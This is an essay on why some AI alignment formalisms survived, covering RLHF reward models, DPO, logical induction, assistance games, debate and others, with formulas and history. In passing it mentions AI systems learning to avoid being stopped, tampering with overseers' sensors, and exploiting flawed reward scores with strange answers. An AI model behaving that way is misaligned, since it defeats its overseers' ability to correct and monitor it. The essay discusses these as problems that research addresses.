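# Why some alignment formalisms survived: their own merits, institutional sponsorship or timing

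## What counts as a formalism, as survival and as backing

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Since the mid-2010s, researchers at universities, AI companies and non-profit institutes have proposed games, probability models and optimality conditions that state part of this problem precisely enough to prove theorems about it or compute with it. One of these formalisms is used to train most leading chatbots, several support a modest research literature, and a few appear mainly in the background sections of papers about something else. Some that fared badly were at least as rigorous as the one used for chatbots.

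The reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the function until it tends to score the chosen answer higher. The usual statistical form, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ at $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$ over all the recorded choices, with $a$ as the chosen answer. A language model then learns to produce answers that score well, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) reports that most preference tuning of language models uses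 Bradley–Terry reward models, and names Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the systems trained with RLHF.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not had time to check. Standard probability theory doesn't help, because it requires anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be just as certain of every claim that follows, including claims about digits of π that nobody has computed. Their solution treats each mathematical sentence as a share that pays one dollar if true, and the reasoner's probability as the share price. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and has finite risk tolerance can earn unlimited profit against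 those prices.

Much follows from that single condition. A logical inductor's beliefs become consistent in the limit. It learns to assign about 10% probability to the claim that a far-off digit of π is a 7, provided no quick method predicts the digit. It also forms accurate beliefs about its own beliefs while avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference. The paper includes an algorithm that meets the condition. As theory, this is far richer than the one-line Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Yet Lambert's chapters on training language models, which run from instruction tuning to distillation, do not include logical induction.

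### Formalism, intrinsic trait, timing and sponsorship

A formalism is a mathematical definition or model of an alignment problem. A typical one is the assistance game (formerly called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL), in which a machine helps a person whose goal it must infer from what the person does. RLHF is a training procedure, and the formalism inside it is the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant from 2023, uses the same pairwise choices and solves the same optimisation problem as RLHF, but it adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. Whether this means the reward model survived or was replaced depends on how narrowly one defines the formalism. It seems fairer to count direct preference optimisation as a descendant, since its derivation still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

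An intrinsic trait is a property of the formalism that someone could have stated before knowing how it would fare. The clearest case is the amount of computation it needs. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues listed the drawbacks of their own algorithm: it uses resources inefficiently, it has no means of selecting what to reason about, and its guarantees hold only asymptotically, with poor convergence bounds, or in the limit. They called the account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", a judgment that did not depend on hindsight. "Engineers like it" is not an intrinsic trait, because it is part of what needs explaining.

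Timing concerns whether the hardware, software, data and public interest that a formalism needs exist when it appears. Singular learning theory is an example. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many different parameter settings compute the same function. Classical theory gives a model with $d$ parameters, fitted to $n$ examples, a complexity penalty of $\frac{d}{2}\log n$. Watanabe's theorem replaces $\frac{d}{2}$ with a number $\lambda$, which is never larger, is often smaller, and reflects how plentiful the nearly optimal settings are. His book on the theory appeared in 2009, well before large neural networks gave alignment researchers a pressing use for it. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey written to recruit mathematicians, explains that such networks can fit even randomly labelled data perfectly, so bounds that count parameters cannot explain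 why they predict well on new data.

Sponsorship, or backing, is whatever an organisation gives a formalism: money, staff, computing power, publicity or a place in a product. A formalism can receive some of these without the others, so it helps to separate four forms of backing.

Grants can sustain a formalism that no company uses. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses only partly describe the world, belongs to a research programme called the learning-theoretic agenda. Shallow Review, a database of research agendas in technical AI safety as of 2025, lists three staff for the programme. The programme's listed funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and two British public bodies, so "philanthropic" funding now includes some government money.

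Laboratory staff and compute are a different kind of resource, on a different scale. Arb Research, which compiles the review behind the database, estimated that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on "iterative alignment", the everyday tuning of models after their initial training. But laboratory staff can also work on theory that isn't used in any known product. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind did much of the early work on causal influence diagrams, graphs for reasoning about what an agent has an incentive to do.

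Publishing at a mainstream venue brings attention and, for academics, career credit. Assistance games appeared in 2016 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the short statement of logical induction, appeared at a small specialist meeting on rationality and knowledge.

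Product use is hard to classify because the same kind of fact can be a cause or an outcome, and only the dates distinguish the two. When OpenAI credited RLHF in its 2022 announcement of ChatGPT, that was backing, because it gave other companies a reason to copy the method and pay for the data. Their continued use of reward models in 2026 is survival.

### Three measures of survival

A formalism survives if people still use it years after publication. This use can take at least three forms: developers train real systems with it, researchers build new theorems, algorithms or experiments on it, or researchers use its terms to state their own problems or to say how their work differs. A formalism can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

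Assistance games survive as a research topic, and the name is widely used, but there is no sign of a major language model trained this way. Two papers from July 2026 work on them directly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives computationally efficient algorithms that let the human and the assistant each learn a near-optimal policy over repeated interactions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves the game exactly for problems where a single step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty, and notes that the general planning problem still takes too much computation to solve while the robot is running. The five papers listed in Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* overstate the amount of research, since only two have assistance games in the title, and another is about helping people *without* inferring their rewards, which omits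 the central step of the original model.

Reward models show a milder mismatch in the other direction. They are used routinely, but Lambert sees the main innovation in post-training as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned score with an automatic check, such as whether code runs or a sum is right.

Causal influence diagrams still have a literature, and their vocabulary is still in use. A diagram contains chance variables, decisions and utilities, with arrows into a decision showing what the agent knows when it chooses. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to state the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. Levine uses the same language to present a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt: if an agent chooses nearly optimally under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, its choices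 determine an approximate causal model of that environment. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (November 2026) uses only the vocabulary. It credits the diagrams with formalising agents' incentives but does not use them, because it aims to install a mechanism in a running agent and measure whether behaviour changes.

A formalism can survive as vocabulary through only a brief mention. Quantilizers are agents that choose from the top fraction $q$ of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, on the theory that extreme optimisation of a flawed score causes the damage. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) mentions them in one sentence of its survey of related work.

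Logical induction is harder to classify. A decade after its introduction, Levine offers it to mathematicians as a precise account of how one program might form graded confidence about what another will do. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) is closer to practice. It scores a language model's stated probabilities by how much guaranteed profit a bounded trader could extract from them, and proposes this score as a training objective. Its resemblance to logical induction does not show that it derives from it, because both build on Bruno de Finetti's argument that incoherent beliefs expose their holder to sure losses.

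Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, appears in laboratory plans but has no documented use in a product. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names "amplified oversight", the family of methods that includes debate, as one of its main ways of building an aligned model.

The table compares ten formalisms on all three measures as of late 2026. The year and first sponsor are those of the work that launched each formalism, usually within alignment research. The paper counts are Shallow Review's for 2025 and are rough, because its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and sorted papers by research agenda, which rarely matches a single formalism.

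| Formalism | What it is | Year | First sponsor | Use in real systems | Active research | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward models | Score fitted to people's choices between pairs | 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Standard | Strong, though attention is moving to verifiable rewards | Universal |
| Assistance games | Machine helps a person whose goal it must infer | 2016 | University of California, Berkeley | None known | Active: 5 papers, new algorithms in 2026 | Strong |
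| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a judge | 2018 | OpenAI | None known | Active: 6 papers | Strong |
| Safe interruptibility | Conditions under which a learner does not learn to avoid being stopped | 2016 | DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | None known | No entry of its own | Weak; "corrigibility" is the commoner word |
| Impact measures | Penalty for side effects on the surroundings | 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute | None known | No entry of its own | Unclear |
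| Logical induction | Probabilities for unproved claims that no efficient trader can exploit | 2016 | MIRI | None known | Slight; related ideas in 2026 | Strong among theorists |
| Quantilizers | Choice from the top fraction of actions | 2016 | MIRI | None known | Weak: 4 papers on mild optimisation of all kinds | Present |
| Causal influence diagrams | Graphs of what an agent knows, decides and values | 2019 | DeepMind | None known | Active: new theorems in 2026 | Strong |
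| Infra-Bayesianism | Learning theory for agents with incomplete hypotheses | 2020 | MIRI | None known | Small: 6 papers in the wider agenda | Narrow |
| Singular learning theory | Geometry of models with redundant parameters | 2009; in alignment from about 2023 | Tokyo Institute of Technology; later the non-profit Timaeus | None known; a tool for studying networks | Active: 14 papers, shared with neighbouring topics | Growing |

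The rows for safe interruptibility and impact measures rest on the weakest evidence. The entry closest to safe interruptibility covers corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to accept correction) and lists nine papers, some of which may well use the older definitions under another name. "None known" is also uncertain. Lambert points out that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of how they train them, so a company could be using one of these ideas without outsiders knowing.

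Still, the column on real systems contains only one clear success, so any account of why formalisms reach products depends heavily on the history of one case. But research activity and vocabulary vary enough across the ten formalisms to allow some comparison.

There are three proposed explanations. The first is that formalisms survived on their own merits, so those that needed little computation, were easy to fit to data and tolerated error lasted, and the rest did not. The second is that formalisms survived through sponsorship by laboratories, funders and conferences, and that others of similar quality might have done as well with the same support. The third is that survival depended on timing, so a formalism lasted if the models, computing power, data and public interest it needed were available, or about to be, when it appeared.

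## The view that the formalisms' own properties decided

On this view, whether a formalism lasts depends on whether people can use it and it works, not on who paid for its development or how eminent its creators are. Paul Christiano (2023) takes roughly this position on technology in general in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In an argument about RLHF, which he had helped to develop at OpenAI, he told a critic who emphasized contingency that he tends to think "fundamentals matter more".

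The case rests on five traits:

- People can collect the data needed to estimate the formalism's unknown quantities.
- Its objective suits the optimisers that engineers already use. For neural networks, that means gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the parameters in whatever direction reduces an error.
- It still gives useful results when its assumptions are false.
- It describes systems that exist.
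- Someone can use it without accepting a larger theory of values or rationality.

Logical induction does badly on this list. Its algorithm is impractical, it describes an idealised reasoner, and it has no parameters that an engineer could fit to data. The reward model does well on all five.

### The reward model against the list

Written out in full, the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

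$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B).$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. If A leads by 1 point, the probability that a person chooses A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. The training loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, if the person chooses A, and $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31, if the person chooses B. The correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong when the person chooses B. The scores can also be used to predict comparisons that nobody has made. If A leads B by 1 point and B leads C by 1 point, A leads C by 2, and the model predicts that 88% of people would choose A over C.

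The data turned out to be affordable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose three-stage recipe became the standard one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a screening test. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, first learned to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and ranking nine answers yielded 36 pairwise comparisons. A smaller network, with 6 billion parameters, learned from these rankings to score answers. In the last stage, the language model answered 31,000 prompts and reinforcement learning trained it to write answers that scored well, with no further human labels.

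The amount of computation was small too. Ouyang and colleagues measured it in petaflop/s-days, where one is a day's work for a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Imitation took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining computation.

Bradley–Terry assumes that a single set of scores underlies everyone's choices. This was plainly false of the contractors, who agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. To see how much that mattered, Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' choices and tested them on the fifth's. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out and 72.4% for the groups in the training data, so the false assumption lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. But OpenAI had screened all these people and given them the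 same instructions, which makes the experiment weak evidence about populations that disagree more deeply.

A second weakness needed a repair. A reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from, and a language model that pursues the score hard enough will find strange answers that score well and read badly. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

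$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the starting model. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At $\beta=0.1$, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start receives a penalty of 0.23 points. The Bradley–Terry model does not require this penalty. Engineers added it, so the tolerance for false assumptions is partly due to their work rather than to the formula.

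The method hardly needs a larger theory, since a company can train a reward model without deciding what values are or whether people are rational. Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned their model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

### Direct preference optimisation

Researchers took years to discover that the formula and the penalty could be merged into one supervised loss. *Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University (2023), showed how to do this with a three-step derivation.

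For any reward $r$, the model that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words, take the starting model's probabilities, boost the answers with high rewards, and rescale so that everything sums to one. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute for a language model. So the next step is to solve for the reward instead:

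$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Finally, put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. The two answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and because only the difference in rewards counts, the troublesome term cancels. With $y_w$ as the chosen answer and $y_l$ as the rejected one, what remains is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

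This is the old loss with log-ratios in place of scores. When training begins, the model equals its starting point, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69, the value for a coin flip. To reach the 1-point lead of the earlier example at $\beta=0.1$, training must shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens (words or pieces of words), a change of only about 5% on each of 200 tokens is enough.

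Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, the change of variables can express every reward function that makes a difference in a Bradley–Terry model. They tested the method on models of up to 6 billion parameters, where it matched or beat RLHF at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. The cancellation works because only differences in score count in the formula, which has been true since 1952 and owes nothing to any sponsor. The method is therefore probably the best evidence for the view that merit decides.

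The method's later history fits this view less neatly, because it went largely unused for months and then succeeded with the same mathematics. The paper appeared in May 2023, but Lambert reports that no clearly influential model used the method until that autumn. Then Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, two openly released models that he worked on, succeeded with it after their developers found that it needed a lower learning rate (the size of each training step). Christopher Manning, a Stanford co-author of the paper, thanked Lambert for "saving DPO".

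The simpler method did not replace the harder one either. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much less work to implement and more stable to train than RLHF. Yet Lambert writes that methods based on reinforcement learning "continue to win out" because they tend to produce better models, even though they need far more infrastructure. If ease of optimisation were decisive, DPO should have won out instead. Ease seems to matter until a method is feasible, after which developers with enough money choose on results.

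### Adoption by rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta compete for the same customers and staff, and none of them gains by promoting a rival's method. All four have trained assistants with reward models fitted to people's preferences. Meta did five rounds of this training for Llama 2. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, used about a million preference pairs for Tülu 3 and published the recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly with automatically checked rewards, but returned to preference reward models in the final stage. No single sponsor funds all of these organizations, and if preference reward models didn't work, some of them should have found that out and stopped spending money on them.

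In 2023 many companies doubted that they needed RLHF, and several developers tried to do without it. Lambert recalls a common phrase of the time, "instruction tuning is enough for alignment", meaning that imitating good answers would do. The doubt lasted longest among open projects, which could not afford preference data at $100,000 to $1 million. Since late 2023, he writes, some form of preference tuning has been a basic requirement for releasing a good model. Prestige does not explain this shift well, because OpenAI's success with ChatGPT was already famous while these groups were holding out. Lambert has a stake in these methods because he built his career on them, but he does describe people who changed their minds against their own financial interest.

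The first few adopters were hardly independent of one another. *What just happened?*, a critical history by Richard Ngo (2026), a former researcher at both DeepMind and OpenAI, follows the people who moved between the laboratories. Geoffrey Irving started the OpenAI team that first applied RLHF to language models, then moved to DeepMind and led the work on Sparrow, its first dialogue model trained with RLHF. Dario Amodei, who had been Christiano's manager at OpenAI and had urged him to use real human feedback from the start, went on to lead Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had made a similar point in a 2023 comment on Christiano's post. He argued that no other laboratory focused on capabilities except Anthropic had built its own RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT, and he discounted Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI.

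Later adopters had no such personal ties, but by then OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT used RLHF. When a dozen companies copy one famous product, their choices are much closer to one independent trial than to twelve.

The argument from adoption still holds in a narrower form, because copying better explains why a company tries a method than why it keeps using it. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, expected Sparrow to fail because, as Ngo quotes him, "just using RL seemed too easy", but the result changed his mind. Irving's move explains why DeepMind tried the method, but not why it worked.

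Developers have also moved towards automatic rewards for mathematics and code, but they still use reward models for tone, helpfulness and other qualities that no program can check. Companies would have more reason to divide tasks in roughly this way if they were measuring their results than if they were following a fashion.

### RLHF's part in ChatGPT's success

The companies that copied RLHF were responding to its merits if it made ChatGPT good. Otherwise, they may have copied an incidental feature of a popular product.

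Christiano thinks RLHF contributed little to ChatGPT's reception. He writes in his post that imitation learning "works nearly as well", and adds in the comments that ChatGPT's effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. He attributes the reception to ChatGPT being easy to access and talking directly to the public, whereas earlier models had served developers. He also thinks people had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3.

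As evidence, Christiano compared two OpenAI models from 2022. The company trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and text-davinci-002 without one, and he judged the difference between them real but modest. The comparison is imperfect, as other commenters pointed out, because the models may have differed in their underlying data, and text-davinci-002 had also learned from human judgments, since OpenAI had trained it on the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. The comparison still suggests that a company could get much of the benefit of human feedback without a reward model.

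Habryka disagreed, and so does Ngo. Both cite Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot released in early 2023, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF. But in the 2023 discussion, the claim that Sydney lacked RLHF was a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Another commenter replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that even text-davinci-002 did not, which suggests some other kind of poor training.

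Ngo's main evidence is the InstructGPT result. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ngo adds in brackets that the larger model had had supervised fine-tuning, but the text of the InstructGPT paper states the result against GPT-3 without any fine-tuning. The confusion may come from the chart of these results, which also includes a supervised 175B model as the baseline for every other model. The comparison shows that RLHF and the supervised stage before it, taken together, improved the contractors' ratings more than a hundredfold increase in size did. It doesn't show how much RLHF contributed on its own, which is the point in dispute.

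The same paper has a better comparison, in which InstructGPT beat the supervised 175B model 73.4% of the time. In Bradley–Terry terms that is a lead of almost exactly 1 point, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly as well". Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, suggested to Ngo that InstructGPT was probably overfitted to the contractors who judged it. Ouyang and colleagues had partly addressed this by hiring separate contractors who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

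Still, the comparison was uneven. The RLHF model benefited from 33,000 ranked prompts that weren't used to train the supervised model, and its final stage used twelve times as much computing power as the supervised training. The paper doesn't test what spending the same money on better written dialogues would have achieved.

Christiano and Ngo are also answering somewhat different questions. Paid judges could prefer one version 73% of the time even if the public would have taken up either in large numbers. One commenter on Christiano's post suggested that RLHF does less to improve a model's good answers than to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide what to release largely by how bad the bad ones are. If so, the reward model could matter a great deal to OpenAI and rather little to the average user. Both men also have a stake in the answer. Ngo was arguing that Christiano's work had sped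 up dangerous technology, and Christiano was defending it against that charge, which is weaker if RLHF hardly mattered.

The reward model probably earned its place on quality, but its rapid adoption by everyone else may owe more to the launch of ChatGPT than to the 1-point lead. Christiano would expect RLHF to have spread in either case. He argues that someone was bound to do it sooner or later, and that if it hadn't caught on, the most likely reason would have been that cruder methods worked just as well.

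### Traits that someone could have named beforehand

The main objection to this argument is that anyone can study a winner and list its features. If assistance games had become the industry standard, a report like this one might now praise them for representing uncertainty about human goals. The objection has force, but it applies less to those of the five traits that could have been established before the outcome.

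Computational complexity is the safest property to cite, because a theorem about how much computation a problem requires holds whatever happens afterwards. It counts against assistance games, whose planning problem requires a lot of computation, and against logical induction. The reward model's advantage was just as provable. Its loss, $-\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)$, is convex in the difference between the scores, which means that it curves upwards everywhere. If the scores are a weighted sum of measured features, gradient descent therefore cannot get trapped in a local minimum that is not global. Neural networks lose that guarantee, but the loss remains smooth and takes little computation.

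The availability of data is a harder case. People estimated the cost of human comparisons in advance, but many got it wrong. Christiano recalls that before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many in alignment, thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical. An experiment that year on simulated robots and Atari games showed otherwise. His own attempt with a language model a few months later did not look promising enough to scale up. Informed people in 2016 denied a trait that looks obvious in 2026, and part of the change came from better models and hardware, not from the formalism. Tolerance of false assumptions was even harder to judge in advance, since nobody could have measured it without building the system.

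In March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Ouyang and colleagues warned that a technique with a high "alignment tax", the performance a model loses on other tasks when developers align it, "might not see adoption". InstructGPT's scores at first fell on public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining data into the last stage of training recovered most of the loss, and they concluded that RLHF was a low-tax technique. RLHF's later spread supports their view, but they were judging their own method, which their employer was already using in its products.

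Where the traits can be fixed in advance, they are more useful for ruling out formalisms than for predicting which will survive. Quantilizers, for example, require only a source of candidate actions and a way to score them. An engineer could draw a thousand candidates, rank them, and choose at random from the best hundred. No complexity result shows this to be intractable, and the method is designed to cope with a score that is wrong. Anyone applying the list of traits in 2016 would have had little reason to reject quantilizers, yet no company is known to use them.

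## The view that laboratories and funders decided

Quantilizers may never have had a serious trial. A fair trial would need a large language model, people to judge its answers and engineers to tune the procedure, and few organisations had all of these in the early 2020s. On the view that sponsors decided, this is typical. Most formalisms have faults, and repairing them costs money, so an organisation that chooses a formalism also chooses which one gets repaired. RLHF needed a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and direct preference optimisation needed a lower learning rate. Nobody knows how much the other formalisms would have improved with a few years of funded work.

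The view doesn't require reward models to be bad, only that they had rivals worth developing.

### From a laboratory's choice to common practice

An organisation first picks a line of work, often on thin evidence, and then hires people to pursue it. RLHF is the best-documented example. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI $30 million for general support. The grant was not specifically for human feedback, but OpenAI and DeepMind ran the first large RLHF experiments that year.

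OpenAI then supplied computing power as well as salaries. According to Ngo's *What just happened?*, Dario Amodei pushed for larger language models, arguing in part that alignment research needed them. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough to discuss human values with the people giving it feedback. He later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics processors. Geoffrey Irving recalled that his colleagues struggled for a while to get language models to follow instructions, and then decided to make the models stronger. A university group with a rival formalism couldn't have solved its problems by training a stronger model.

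Laboratories also paid for labellers, code and data. OpenAI could pay for human rankings that most open projects could not afford. A laboratory that releases such material in effect subsidises everyone who adopts its method. Google DeepMind did something similar in 2024 for interpretability, the study of what a network's internal computations represent. It released Gemma Scope, a collection of trained tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler components.

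Researchers also carry methods from one laboratory to another. When Irving moved to DeepMind, most of the few people there who took artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously thought it would need a body, at least a simulated one, and the company had paid little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues about them, but he could urge them to move quickly. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and Sparrow followed.

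In the last step, a laboratory releases a product that others copy. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, an OpenAI project that taught a language model to answer questions using a web browser. John Schulman, who worked on it, presented it partly as alignment research, since a model that can look things up ought to be more honest. A researcher from the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". The team kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training, and dropped the unreliable browsing. If that is right, the team used the method it already had, and nobody had to compare RLHF with its rivals before the most influential product launch in the field.

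Every company that copied ChatGPT trained more engineers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and gave data vendors another customer, which made the next adoption cheaper. A formalism that was not adopted early had to compete with this trained workforce and established supply of data, as well as with the 1952 Bradley-Terry model that RLHF used.

### Selection of thinkers and problems

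John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theory, applied a similar argument to people in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He imagines a chief executive called Sam, who wants to win the race to AGI and also needs a safety strategy. Sam consults two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's account of the risks rules out racing, while Paul's, on a generous reading, sometimes permits it. So Sam makes Paul's account the company's official view, and the version that spreads through the company is more favourable to racing than anything Paul believes. Sam could do this without being cynical, simply because he finds Paul's argument more welcome. The names match those of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Paul Christiano.

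The second part concerns newcomers. Alice works on getting AI systems to report what they know. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress, and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate. He soon gets small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people start on each of two problems, and every six months funders renew only those with results, who are 80% of the people still working on the easier problem and 20% of those still working on the harder one. After 18 months, about 51 people remain on the easier problem and one on the harder, even if nobody has changed their mind about which problem matters more.

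Wentworth thinks people also steer themselves toward easier problems. In his example, Carol notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on. She sees no way to start on this, so within seconds she turns back to something easier and comes up with reasons for doing so afterwards.

The story about Sam is an argument about sponsorship, but the one about Alice and Bob is partly an argument about merit. Alice leaves because she can't find a way to start on her problem, and how quickly a formalism yields results depends at least partly on the formalism itself. The funders' impatience also matters, because they would have kept different people if they had been willing to wait ten years for results.

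Wentworth's examples are hypothetical, and he says he takes for granted his main premise that most of the field is "streetlighting", like the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. There is some evidence for the story about Sam, however. Ngo recalls Altman, OpenAI's leader, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would be safer because it would use up spare computing power that might otherwise allow a sudden jump later. Christiano had made related arguments in writing. Ngo then learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the computing power he had called a danger. The episode fits Wentworth's pattern closely, except that Altman adopted a reason for speed, not a formalism.

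Replies to the post disputed its premise. One later reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. Another commenter pointed out that such mathematical theory lacks reliable feedback from reality, which gives people a respectable reason to leave it. Even Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise the theory conference that Wentworth presented as a model, found the blanket dismissal silly and called research on debate vitally important.

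Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that most alignment work is indeed poor and that incentives are partly to blame, but he thought this was true of every field, including those that advance quickly. In language models, for example, work that experts thought shallow turned out to be real progress. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and few people at first noticed the papers on scaling laws (formulas that predict how performance improves with size) or even the one on GPT-3. Gao was defending everyday alignment research, but his example also supports the sponsorship view, because OpenAI paid for scaling through years when academic opinion was against it. Wentworth answered that alignment differs in that its most *popular* work is poor. He excepted interpretability, which he thought could plausibly succeed if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

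### Theory and engineering at the same laboratory

Around 2018, three proposals were circulating for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge without help. They were Christiano's iterated amplification, Irving's debate and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling. *What just happened?* describes how engineering at OpenAI diverged from these theories almost immediately.

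Iterated amplification shows the separation most clearly. Its argument is roughly that if a system that imitates a person is safe, then many such imitators working together can be more capable than the person and still safe. The argument depends on imitation, but the papers that Christiano and his colleagues later published about language models all added reinforcement learning, because it gave better performance. Ngo writes that someone who cared only about capabilities, and who had seen what was coming, would have done very similar work.

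The researchers had justified RLHF as a first step towards something more principled, but Ngo thinks the next step more or less never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither went far. He adds that Anthropic, beginning with its *Constitutional AI* paper, handed more and more of the judging to AI models instead of designing ways for people to verify what the models do.

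This history counts against the simplest version of the sponsorship view. OpenAI sponsored iterated amplification and the reward model in the same years, and largely the same people worked on both, but only the reward model reached a product. OpenAI's name and wealth cannot explain the difference, since both ideas benefited from them. A more careful version of the view is that OpenAI funded a few salaries for the theory but gave the reward model engineers, contractors, computing power and a product launch. That is probably true, but the obvious explanation for the unequal support is that reward models improved the company's products.

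The comments on Ngo's post contain some evidence that laboratories have this preference. One commenter, who co-wrote *Safetywashing*, a paper on safety benchmarks, reported that scores on about half of the benchmarks tested, including those for alignment with human preferences, correlated closely with models' general capabilities. A company can pay for research of that kind out of its ordinary product budget. Another commenter, Raemon, argued that AI companies have a natural motive to solve problems that are easy to see, but not obscure ones. A chatbot that ignores instructions embarrasses its maker within a day, but few customers would notice that it had no coherent way to assign probabilities to unproved theorems. Companies therefore have no natural motive to fund logical induction, however good the mathematics is.

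Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended the laboratories' decision to work on RLHF before more complex methods such as debate. If a team built a successful debate system without first trying RLHF as a baseline, nobody could tell whether the debates had helped. The system might have benefited only from the human judgments used to train it, which RLHF would have used just as well. Marks also thinks it basically inevitable that progress on alignment makes AI more commercially valuable, because many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults. On his account, one would expect good alignment research to attract a commercial sponsor.

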